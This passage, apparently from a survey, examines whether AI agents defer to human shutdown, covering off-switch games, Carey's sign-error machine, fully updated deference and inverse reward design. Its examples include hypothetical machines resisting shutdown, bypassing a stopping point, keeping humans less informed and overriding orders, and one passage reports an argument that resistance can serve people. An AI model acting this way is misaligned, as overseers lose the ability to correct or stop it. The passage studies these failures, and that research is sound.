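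The whole gain comes from the legacy code that now runs on version 1.0. Garber and colleagues point out that asking can also be a signal. If the assistant asks about everything, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked, but if it asks only about modern code, she can infer from the question that the code is modern. In this example, she makes the same decisions either way.

The AI can always defer without loss when the human knows everything the AI knows, as in the original off-switch game. An AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues found cases in which informing the human better does not make the AI defer more.

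In one of them, the operating system has three versions, and the user at first sees only the first digit of the version number. The assistant always asks before running code, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, the average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code. She now refuses on version 1.0, which prevents a crash with that type but would block a small gain with the other. The assistant therefore runs the other type without asking. Giving the AI *less* information can also make it defer less.

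These results do not depend on the human working out why the AI has asked her. Garber and colleagues also studied a human who considers only what she can see for herself, and the counterexamples still held. They also found that informing this human better can make the outcome worse. In their example, a human who could tell three situations apart averaged 1/3 of a point, while one who could not tell two of them apart averaged 1/2. The better-informed human refused in a situation where the action was bad on average, although the AI could have screened out the bad cases itself. An AI in this position has an incentive to keep her less informed.

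### Why a little communication can reduce deference

The AI can share its private information by describing what it sees. Letting the players send more messages can never lower their payoff, but it can make the AI defer less if the AI still can't send enough messages to describe everything.

The table below adapts an example by Garber and colleagues, with the payoffs scaled down and one raised slightly to break a tie. An AI has one of three software patches ready to install, and the human knows which of four machines needs it. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

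| Machine | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| C | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| D | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the AI can't tell the human which patch it has, it does best by always asking. The human approves only for machine D, and the payoffs of the approved combinations add up to 30. The total would be 29.5 if the AI installed patch 3 without asking.

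If the AI can attach one of two labels to its question, it can use one for patch 1 and the other for patch 2. The human then approves patch 1 on machines A and D and patch 2 on machines B and D, which contributes 15 + 15 = 30. The AI has no label left for patch 3, so it installs that patch without asking, which adds 9.5 and brings the total to 39.5. If it always asked, two patches would have to share a label, and the best total would be 39. With three labels, each patch can have its own, so the AI goes back to always asking, for a total of 41.5.

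The AI stops asking about patch 3 because a wrong decision there does little damage, and it needs its two labels for the patches where a wrong decision can do a lot. Garber and colleagues extend the construction to cases where one extra message takes the AI from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

Their results concern a single decision in which asking for human feedback carries no penalty, and they leave open whether such cases are common in practice. They show that a rational human and a shared payoff do not guarantee deference.

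*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds by making deference a goal in its own right and adding a separate utility for telling the truth. Without the second, a system that values deference might talk people into pressing the switch for false reasons. According to the paper, better-informed humans no longer make the system less deferential under this scheme, whatever each side knows and even if the human sometimes chooses wrongly. Because the designers specify deference as a goal, it does not depend on the system being unsure of what people want.

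### Whether overriding a mistaken human is a fault

A robot that bypasses a fallible human may be serving her well. The confident hotel assistant books without asking because its user gains more that way on average, and the toddler is safer without the switch. Milli and colleagues likewise found that their disobedient robot gives its owner more of what she wants than an obedient one could. In the file-deletion example, the assistant's policy is by definition the one with the highest payoff for the user.

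Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in a model may not capture everything a person wants. A policy that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff could then be worse for her than calculated.

Neth accepts that the robot is acting rationally given its beliefs, but points out that its reasoning is only as good as its prior. A robot that is very confident of its plan will treat a refusal as a probable mistake, which is alarming unless the confidence is justified. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough of the plan and slightly doubtful of people's answers, it will go ahead without asking.

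Such cases might be rare, but Neth does not find this reassuring, because one failure could be irreversible and people give misleading signals about their preferences too often to justify calling the risk tiny. Neth also sees a dilemma in trying to prove that a machine will defer. A proof needs strong assumptions about the machine and the human, which may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little.

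Uncertainty about the objective was supposed to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want. But if people's answers can mislead, designers have to get the prior right instead, which Neth presumes is just as hard. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and a designer gives the confident assistant's prior to an assistant whose users are like those of the less confident one. The assistant will book without asking, which is worth 10 points to its users on average, whereas asking first would have been worth 17.48.

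## When the AI's prior is wrong or it has nothing left to learn

A hotel assistant with the wrong prior loses its users a few points per booking. Other errors in a machine's starting beliefs can make it ignore an order to stop, even when the human never makes a mistake and the machine receives her orders without error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a small game built around one such error. An incorrigible machine does not accept correction, and CIRL is the original name of the assistance game.

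### A game with a sign error

A machine chooses between a safe path, worth 1 to the human, and a risky path, worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. She orders the machine to take one of the paths. The machine assumes that she gives a random order less than 1% of the time and otherwise orders the better path. It then takes the path with the higher expected value.

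In one machine in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. This machine calculates the value of the risky path as 2 + 52θ:

| | Safe path | Risky path if θ = 0 | Risky path if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 2 | −50 |
| Faulty machine's estimate | 1 | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine takes the risky path whatever she orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It has goal uncertainty and a correct prior over θ, but it calculates that a sensible human would always order the risky path, so it treats an order to take the safe one as a mistake.

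The machine is faulty and θ is 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the human then loses 50, which lowers her expected score by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in the remaining 95% of cases, which adds at most 1.9 to her expected score, so no strategy can make it positive. If she always orders the better path and the working machines obey, she averages about −1.05.

Carey then adds a point on the risky path where the human can order the machine to shut down, which is worth 0. The order alone does not help, because the faulty machine compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on. It helps if the machine is hard-wired to obey. The human can then order the safe path, and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one anyway. A working machine earns her 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9.

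However, the faulty machine has information about the wiring. If it can go around the point where she can stop it, it does, and her expected score is negative again.

Rewarding the machine for shutting down does not reliably solve this. A large reward makes the working machines shut down too, as in Thornley's model. A scheme called *utility indifference* sets the reward so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown once it reaches the stopping point. The machine then accepts shutdown if the detour brings even a tiny loss, but takes the detour if it brings a tiny gain, perhaps because the machine can use the button's parts for something else. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss.

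In Carey's game, the same error that makes the machine dangerous also removes its reason to obey. This matters because people need a shutdown button most when something else in the machine has gone wrong. The game is consistent with the off-switch theorems, which assume that the machine draws correct conclusions about the human's objective. Carey chose the 10% and the −50 for illustration, so the game does not show how common such errors are.

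### Errors that more evidence does not correct

Milli and colleagues suggested a test for faulty models. The machine obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds and checks whether its model predicts those orders well. If the predictions are good, the machine starts to use its own judgment. Otherwise, it obeys permanently.

Carey describes a machine that would pass this test and still do harm. It cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. The human orders the good action every time, and the machine predicts her orders perfectly. After the trial, it takes the bad action in every round. If the good action was shutting down, the machine then permanently ignores orders to shut down.

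A missing feature can have a similar effect. Suppose the garden robot's possible objectives differ only in how many points it loses per step. Crossing the flower bed takes 8 steps on average and the path takes 10, so crossing the bed scores higher under every objective the robot considers. When the designer orders it to take the path, it concludes that she has made a mistake, and it would learn nothing about flowers however often she repeated the order.

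Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one in a thousand that she would lose 8 points if it crushed the flowers. She orders the path 90% of the time if she cares about them and 10% of the time if she does not, so each order for the path multiplies the odds by nine. The probability reaches 7.5% after two orders and 42% after three. The robot switches to the path once the probability passes 25%, so it switches after the third order. A very low prior therefore delays learning by a few orders, but a prior of zero would stay at zero no matter how many orders she gave.

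Hadfield-Menell, interviewed by Filan (2021), described simulations with the same pattern. Robots whose models lacked some relevant features became confidently wrong, and if enough were missing, they could disobey the first order. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robots eventually ruled them out. He concluded that a robot should weigh its orders only where designers have probably identified what matters, as they may have for driving. Elsewhere it should simply obey for a long initial period.

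Including more features means the human must provide more information before the robot is useful. Carey adds that designers will have to approximate the Bayesian calculations, and that the approximations can contain errors.

Carey would therefore make the switch depend on as little as possible. A small shutdown module, with code simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, would override the rest of the machine. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even if its prior, reward function or list of actions were wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within an assistance game but does not provide one.

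### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also funded Carey's work, has a more general objection. He argues that goal uncertainty stops protecting people once a machine can resolve it without being switched off. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers give a machine a set of possible objectives, a prior over them and a rule for learning from evidence.
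2. The machine expects people to act on the right objective. Otherwise it would have no reason to defer to them.
3. It can therefore learn the objective by observing people, provided that it stays on.
4. Once it knows the objective, it can achieve more than people could without it.
5. It therefore does better by staying on, learning and then acting than by shutting down.
6. When it runs out of useful evidence, it acts on the average of its remaining beliefs, as if it had one fixed objective.
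7. If that objective is not what people want, it has the same reason to resist correction as a literal optimiser.

Suppose a machine thinks three goals are equally likely to be the right one. It scores 1 on whichever goal it pursues and 0 on the others. People are less capable, but they know the right goal and would score 0.6 on it without the machine.

| Machine's choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
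| Pick a goal and act now | 1/3 |
| Shut down and leave the work to people | 0.6 |
| Stay on, learn the goal, then act | 1 |

If the machine had only the first two options, it would shut down. A longer list of goals would strengthen this preference, because each guess would be less likely to be right. With ten equally likely goals, a guess would be worth 0.1, and the machine would shut down even if people could score only 0.2. Even if the machine is already pursuing one goal and rules it out when people reach for the switch, a guess between the other two is worth 0.5, still less than 0.6.

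If the machine can learn first, its decision changes from shutting down to staying on. The learning doesn't have to be perfect. If the machine expects to identify the right goal with probability q, staying on is worth q, which is better than shutting down whenever q is above 0.6.

A machine that plans ahead can resist shutdown from the start, when it is most uncertain, even while it is asking people many questions about what they want. It does not know today which goal is right, but it expects to know tomorrow, when being switched on will be worth 1. Shutting down today would give up that 1 for 0.6. Only a machine that ignored the future would compare 1/3 with 0.6 and shut down.

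Scott Alexander illustrates the argument with a short sketch in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. An AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its makers urge it to let them switch it off, since whatever they do with the universe will at least involve the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, and when they answer red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

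Designers might try to build a machine that doesn't expect to learn anything by observing people. Yudkowsky replies that this would undermine the machine's reason for deferring to them. If people act differently depending on which goal is right, their behaviour is evidence about the goal. If they would act the same way whichever goal was right, and those actions did fairly well on every goal, the machine could probably find actions that did even better on all of them.

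Yudkowsky adds that the machine would resist changes to its learning rule as well as to its current beliefs. To accept such changes, it would need to believe that its own reasoning about its objective will end up wrong, even after taking that belief into account. He compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Yudkowsky does not know whether any decision theory yields reasoning that designers could use here.

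### Russell's replies

In an exchange with Yudkowsky that Alexander published, Russell's main reply was that an AI could become certain of a very bad objective only if its prior ruled out the alternatives. The AI in Alexander's sketch must have started with a prior in which people certainly wanted paperclips but might want different colours. Russell thinks a properly designed system should never have such a prior.

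Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He expects the average of its remaining beliefs to be far from human values at that point, under any learning rule people now know how to state.

Russell also questioned the option of staying on to learn. He pointed out that "keep observing" is an action like any other in the off-switch game, so the machine has a reason to let people veto it unless it is certain they would allow it. People might object because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes.

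To include this risk in the three-goal example, suppose that staying on scores 1 with probability 0.9, but −5 with probability 0.1 because the machine is in the way. Staying on without permission is now worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 from shutting down. If the machine asks, and people switch it off only in the harmful cases, the expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. Asking works well when people object for reasons that the machine's model includes. If they object because all three goals are wrong, the machine cannot represent the objection and may treat it as a mistake, as Carey's faulty machine does.

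Alexander and Russell also disagreed about how much a small error matters. Alexander had written that an AI would resist shutdown even if its final objective differed from the human one by only 0.1%. Russell replied that if people still received 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be far better off than without the machine. That is true if the 0.1% measures lost value, but a small omission from an objective can cause a large loss, as it did when Midas failed to exempt food from his wish.

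Russell also rejected the complaint that a learning rule merely moves the problem up a level. He compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress even before anyone calculates the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he saw no progress on shutdown, because a machine would need correcting only if its rule were imperfect, and in that case it would not allow the correction.

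Alexander did not take a side. He thought the dispute depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

### Bad priors and insurance against them

Ivan Vendrov argued that fully updated deference is really an objection to bad priors. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine considers three possible objectives, but people's true objective may not be among them, in which case the machine gave it zero probability from the start. Vendrov argued that if the true objective is among the three, and the machine is right that shutdown would make people worse off by their own standards, then resisting serves them. If the machine is wrong, it has made a kind of error that could defeat almost any safety method. He was more worried that competition would favour systems that act effectively over systems with accurate beliefs.

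Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Vendrov had set aside the reason people wanted deference. Many researchers expect to get the prior wrong, or expect that the available evidence will never settle what people value, and they hoped deference would protect them if that happened. Fully updated deference shows that goal uncertainty does not provide this protection, because goal uncertainty works only if the designers have already solved the problem they wanted protection from.

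The three-goal example gives a rough value for the insurance. Let r be the probability that the machine ends up with the true objective. People score 1 if it does, 0 if it does not, and 0.6 if they work without the machine. In the last column of the table, people notice when the objective is wrong and switch the machine off before it does any harm.

| r | Machine nobody can stop | No machine | Machine people can stop |
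|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.996 |

If the prior is very probably right, the switch adds little unless a wrong objective is disastrous rather than merely useless. If a wrong objective scores −50, as in Carey's game, a machine that nobody can stop is worth only 0.49 even when r is 0.99, which is less than having no machine. A machine that people can stop is worth 0.996.

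Both sides agree about the two extremes. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if designers had set up the inference correctly and the system had truly resolved its uncertainty, they would not need an off switch. Yudkowsky grants that a prior sure to lead to the true objective would largely solve the problem of building a safe superintelligence. Russell accepts that an AI certain of a fixed objective will not want people to switch it off. They disagree about how likely a good enough prior is, and none of these models can be used to determine that.

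Thorstad questions how bad a wrong objective would be. He argues that an AI that cares somewhat about human preferences may not always do what people want, but that this is far less serious than causing a catastrophe after they have emphatically told it to stop. He compares such an AI to his dog, which disobeys him but will not eat him. If most errors are this mild, the insurance is worth much less than it is at −50. Yudkowsky expects a highly capable machine to cause a catastrophe even if its objective is only slightly wrong, because it would pursue that objective to an extreme.

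Hadfield-Menell also pointed out that people's preferences may change, in which case the machine will always have more to learn. It would then always have a reason to listen to people, but not necessarily a reason to shut down. For example, if the right goal changed every year, a machine that asked people for the new goal each January could still score 1 a year, while people without the machine would score 0.6.

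### When the game has more than one round

The original off-switch game ends after one decision, so the robot has no reason to stay on for later ones. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave let the game continue and dropped the assumptions that the human is always right and that asking her has no downside.

Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds and a robot has two possible actions. Each time the robot acts, the first action loses the human 1 point and the second gains her 1 point, but the robot does not know this. It proposes the first action and she tells it to shut down. Shutting down would end the game with a score of 0. If the robot sits out the round instead, it can propose the second action in the next round and earn up to 99 points. It therefore ignores the order, even though it has correctly understood that the first action was bad.

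Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that none of its other actions is worth proposing either, so it has no reason to stay on.

Human error is harder to repair. The longer a robot's plan, the harder it is for a human to judge, so the robot will expect more mistakes from her and have more reason to overrule her. Freedman and Gleave suggest that she approve only plans that require the robot to check with her before each small step. A commenter objected that small steps can also be hard to judge, since nobody could supervise an AI safely by approving each bit it sent over the internet. Freedman shared this concern.

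Checking each step also takes the human's time. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking. Such a robot may still stop when told to, and Freedman and Gleave doubt that acting without asking should count as a failure. They suggest treating deference as a matter of degree, because the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected.

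That is reassuring only for robots whose model of the human is roughly right. Carey's faulty machine carries out the plan the human rejected. Gleave made this connection in a comment on the post. He wrote that if an AI has learned someone's preferences perfectly, it may be fine that it no longer defers. But suppose the AI is convinced that she loves vanilla ice cream, and she asks for chocolate. It may decide that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes and give her vanilla. Even an AI that started out unsure which flavour she preferred could do this if it assumed that vanilla lovers ask for chocolate as often as chocolate lovers do, because her request would then not change its probabilities.

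According to Gleave, the inventors of the assistance game never believed that it guaranteed deference under the errors Carey introduced. Freedman thinks researchers could either build more accurate models of how people behave or build systems that tolerate errors in those models, perhaps by staying uncertain about which model is right. She prefers the second approach because she thinks nobody can eliminate the errors.

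### Deference without goal uncertainty

Other designs try to make a machine accept shutdown whatever its objective is. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent has preferences only between runs of equal length. For example, it prefers a five-step run with two coins to a five-step run with one, but has no preference between any five-step run and any ten-step run.

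Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent will choose the longer run if it comes with a small bonus, which is why the payments in Carey's game fail when the detour brings a tiny gain. The same bonus doesn't create a preference in an agent that has none, so in principle that agent has no reason to give anything up to avoid the button, even if its objective contains a sign error.

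In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents with a reward function that penalises them for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In one of their grid puzzles, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

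Thorstad objects that this makes agents less capable. Suppose a short run yields at most one coin and a long run at most two. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects two. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time and average 50.5. Both agents receive the maximum usefulness score because the choice of length does not affect it. Cullen and colleagues recognise that this measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

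Such an agent can also do a lot of harm before anyone stops it, because having no preference about how long it runs does not correct its objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a machine can accept correction without benefiting people, and vice versa. Thornley's design could make a machine accept correction, but the machine would still have to learn what people want.

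## Inverse reward design: the designer's reward as evidence

A machine that accepts correction still has to learn what people want, and its own reward function is one source of evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to work out how much a reward function reveals about its designer's true objective. The robot interprets the function in light of the environment the designer had in mind when she wrote it.

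"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, and she writes a reward function that favours dirt. The robot is then used somewhere with lava, which Alice never considered. Her terrain-recognition software gives the lava a meaningless label, the reward function turns the label into an arbitrary number, and the robot may drive into it. The reward function worked well everywhere Alice tested it. A robot that had information about where she tested it could infer that the function was informative about dirt and grass but not about lava.

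### The reward design problem

Inverse reward design (IRD) reverses the problem of choosing a good reward function. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines that problem using a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, and a range of environments. The best reward function gives the agent the highest average fitness across those environments.

The best reward function can differ from fitness. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated agent that gained fitness only by eating but could not eat while thirsty. The most successful reward functions penalised thirst, although drinking had no fitness value of its own. The agent had only 75,000 steps to learn, and the penalty gave it guidance that a perfect learner would not have needed.

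Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a case in which the designer, not the robot, has limited abilities. Their version of the reward design problem has four parts:

- r*, the designer's true objective
- M̃, the training environment, which is a Markov decision process without a reward function
- R̃, the set of proxy rewards she could write
- π(ξ | r̃, M̃), her model of the robot, which gives the probability that it follows each trajectory ξ if she writes the proxy r̃ (a *trajectory* is a whole sequence of states and actions)

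The designer looks for a proxy that makes the robot do well in the environment M̃, as judged by the true objective r*. In IRD, the robot starts with a prior over possible true objectives. It then computes a posterior from the proxy she wrote, the environment she wrote it for, the alternatives she had, and how she expected the robot to behave.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a company making household robots might fit out a warehouse to resemble many kinds of home, and its engineers would adjust the reward until the robot behaved well in all of them. The warehouse would be the training environment, M̃, but M̃ can also exist only in the designer's imagination. He described IRD as an assistance game with two turns, in which the designer writes a proxy reward for M̃ and the robot then acts in a new environment that she could not foresee.

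Software can now do some of the designer's work. In the version of the problem in *RDA* (2026), a person gives an instruction, such as text or a video, and the system searches for a suitable reward function. A score for how well the robot's behaviour matches the instruction replaces r*.

### From the proxy to a posterior

IRD depends on one assumption about the designer. The better a proxy makes the robot behave in the training environment, judged by her true objective, the more likely she is to write it. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out that this asks less of her than the usual approach, because she has to get the incentives right for only one environment. The calculation has five steps:

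1. Describe each trajectory by its *features*, φ(ξ), such as the number of steps, grass squares and lava squares. Its reward is w·φ(ξ), which means each feature multiplied by its weight, all added together. The proxy has weights w̃, and a possible true objective has weights w.
2. Work out how the robot would behave in the training environment if it optimised the proxy, and average the features of that behaviour. The result is φ̃.
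3. Score the behaviour by the possible true objective, which gives w·φ̃.
4. Turn the score into the probability that a designer with true weights w would write this proxy: P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)
5. Apply Bayes' rule, where P(w) is the prior and ∝ means "is proportional to": P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) × P(w)

The *normalising constant* Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities of all the proxies add up to 1.

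A high β here means a competent designer, whereas in the off-switch game it meant an error-prone human. At β = 0, the designer picks a proxy at random, and as β grows, she becomes almost certain to pick one of the best. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify this formula as a model of someone who settles for a choice that is close to the best on average. A designer who settles for less has a lower β.

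The proxy's weights affect the posterior only through φ̃, so two proxies that would make the robot behave identically in training lead to the same posterior.

### A training map without lava

Suppose a robot can reach its target by a dirt path of 10 steps or a shortcut of 6 steps, 4 of them on grass. The map has no lava. The robot knows that every step has a weight of −1, but it doesn't know the designer's true weights for grass and lava squares. The grass weight is equally likely to be 0 or −2, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. That makes six possible objectives, and the designer can write any of them as her proxy.

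The designer assigns −2 to grass and 0 to lava. Under this proxy, the path scores −10 and the shortcut scores −6 − 8 = −14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects the robot to choose better trajectories more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(proxy reward). The robot would then take the path 98.2% of the time, so φ̃ would be about 9.93 steps, 0.07 grass squares and no lava. To keep the numbers simple, suppose instead that the robot always takes the route with the higher proxy reward, so φ̃ is 10 steps, no grass and no lava.

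Let β be 0.5. If the designer's true weight for grass is −2, the three proxies that lead to the path each have a probability of 29.4%, and the three that lead to the shortcut each have 4.0%. If her true weight is 0, these probabilities are the other way round, because the shortcut is then 4 points better than the path. Bayes' rule gives this posterior:

| True weight for grass | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Total |
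|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% | 88.1% |
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 11.9% |
| Total | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The robot is now fairly sure that the designer prefers dirt to grass. It has learned nothing about lava, because its behaviour in training would have been just as good or bad whatever lava was worth to her. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases the robot's confidence in the conclusion about grass from 60% to 98%, but the probability of each lava weight stays at one in three.

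The robot should therefore not take the designer's 0 for lava to mean that lava is harmless. It should be just as unsure about lava if she writes +10 or −10. The −10 case is awkward because a designer who writes −10 has probably thought about lava, and IRD discards that information if her training map has no lava.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) keeps such information when people give instructions in words. In its model, a speaker's preferences affect her words both directly and through the action she wants. Something similar could work for reward functions. Suppose the robot assumes that 30% of designers write the lava weight they really mean and the rest pick one of the three at random. If the designer writes −10, the probability that she means −10 rises from 33% to 53%. But if she writes 0 because she forgot about lava, the probability of 0 also rises to 53%, so the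 robot would need some way to tell a deliberate 0 from an oversight.

### Features that training does not settle

A designer who wants the robot to learn about lava can add some to the training environment. Hadfield-Menell recommended this to Filan as the best response for a designer who notices that something is missing. She can also write a separate reward for each environment, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018). They assume that each proxy depends only on her true objective and its own environment, so the robot can multiply the probabilities from all of them:

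P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M̃₂) × …

Suppose the designer's second map has a dirt path of 10 steps and a shortcut of 6 steps that crosses one lava square. She writes a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt path. With β still at 0.5, the probability that her true weight for lava is −10 rises from 33% to 93%. The probability of 0 falls to 6.5%, and +10 is almost ruled out. The probability that she prefers dirt to grass stays at 88%, because the second map has no grass.

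Including a feature in training does not always make the designer's choice of proxy evidence about that feature. If every route to the target crosses the same bridge, a weight for bridges adds the same amount to every route's score, so the choice of proxy gives no evidence about bridges. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a fixed amount to the features of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, so the posterior depends only on differences between trajectories.

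A feature can also vary between options without affecting which is best. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a designer who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Her flight-shopping program first picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks her work is done. She never penalised overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one in training. The program can infer from her proxy only that the nonstop flight was best, so her attitude to overnight flights remains unknown.

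### Why the robot needs the normalising constant

In the first example, the designer's proxy led to a route with no grass on it, so the evidence about grass comes entirely from the other proxies she could have written. The route scores −10 whether grass is worth 0 or −2, so exp(β w·φ̃) is the same in both cases and only Z̃(w) differs. If grass were harmless, she could have written a proxy that sent the robot along the shortcut for a score of −6, which makes Z̃(w) about 7.4 times as large. Her actual choice is therefore about 7.4 times as likely if she minds grass as if she does not.

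Z̃(w) is hard to compute because it includes a term for every proxy the designer could have written, and for each one the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would have behaved under it. The example needed only six terms and two routes. With ten features and ten possible values for each weight, there would be ten billion proxies.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation "doubly intractable". Many standard methods avoid computing normalising constants by comparing two hypotheses at a time, so that any constant common to both cancels. Z̃(w) does not cancel because it depends on w.

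Mindermann and colleagues saved some computation by storing the robot's behaviour for each proxy and reusing it for every possible true objective. They still had to cut the number of possible true objectives from a million to ten thousand to run an exact version in which the designer could write any of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One is to draw a random sample of weights, solve the planning problem once for each, and add up only those terms. They found that it helped to include the behaviour that would be best for the objective under consideration. In the form given in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, which corrects a slip in the original, the constant is:

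Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the average behaviour for the i-th sampled set of weights, and φ_w is the behaviour that is best for w. A sum of exponentials is often close to its largest term, and φ_w supplies that term. Suppose the robot samples only one proxy, which leads to the dirt path. Without the φ_w term, the robot would never consider the shortcut, and its probability that the designer minds grass would stay at 50%. Including the term raises that probability to 81%, close to the exact answer of 88%.

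The other approximation compares the designer's choice with every possible trajectory, instead of every possible proxy:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns IRD into inverse reinforcement learning with imagined demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do in training under the proxy, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the expert's objective. β is higher when the robot assumes a more skilled designer.

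In the example, a demonstrator who minds grass would take the path 98.2% of the time, and one who does not would take it 1.8% of the time. One imagined demonstration of the path therefore multiplies the odds that the designer minds grass by about 55, and two multiply them by about 3,000. At β = 0.5, the robot counts half a demonstration and reaches an 88% probability that the designer minds grass, the same as the exact method. The methods agree here because the example is symmetric: either mistake loses the designer 4 points. In general they give different answers, since a map may contain trajectories that no proxy would lead the robot to follow.

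### Other ways to learn a reward

Jeon and colleagues show that IRD, inverse reinforcement learning and learning from comparisons can all use the same formula. In each case, a person chooses something, and the robot assumes that she is more likely to choose options that lead to better behaviour. The methods differ in what she chooses from and how the robot translates her choice into behaviour:

| Method | What the person chooses | What she chooses from | Behaviour that the robot scores |
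|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A reward function | Every proxy she could write | What the robot would do in training under that proxy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A trajectory to demonstrate | Every possible trajectory | The demonstration itself |
| Comparisons | The better of two trajectories | The two on offer | The trajectory she picks |

On a map with only two routes, the three methods provide much the same evidence, but they require different skills. Someone who demonstrates a task has to be able to do it. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, whose motors nobody could control directly. A designer who writes a reward function leaves the robot to work out the movements, but she has to express what she wants in numbers.

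To answer a comparison, a person only has to recognise which of two results is better, and her answer can reveal preferences among options that are not the best. In the flight example, the program could ask about a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one, neither of which the designer would book if she could have the $7 nonstop. Her answer would show whether avoiding the overnight flight is worth $2 to her. Mindermann and colleagues point out that a perfect designer who picks the best proxy from a set can give only as many different answers as there are proxies. With six proxies, she can give only six answers, while pairwise comparisons could reveal which of 720 possible rankings is hers.

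IRD makes the robot more uncertain about its objective where training could not have exposed a mistake. Adding random noise to the reward function is a simpler way to create uncertainty, but the noise applies equally to every weight. Suppose the robot treats each of the designer's weights as possibly wrong by up to 1 point. It would then put the weight for grass between −3 and −1, and the weight for lava between −1 and +1. This rules out −10 for lava, the possibility that matters most. More noise would include −10, but it would also make the robot doubt the preference for dirt, which training supports.

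Adding separate noise to each weight also ignores how the weights are related. Suppose two sensors both detect grass and agreed on every square in training. The designer put the whole weight of −2 on one sensor, but she would have seen the same behaviour with the weight on the other sensor, or with −1 on each. Under IRD, the robot learns about the total weight and remains unsure how to divide it. With separate noise, it would become less sure of the total too, and it would not consider that the whole −2 might belong on the other sensor.

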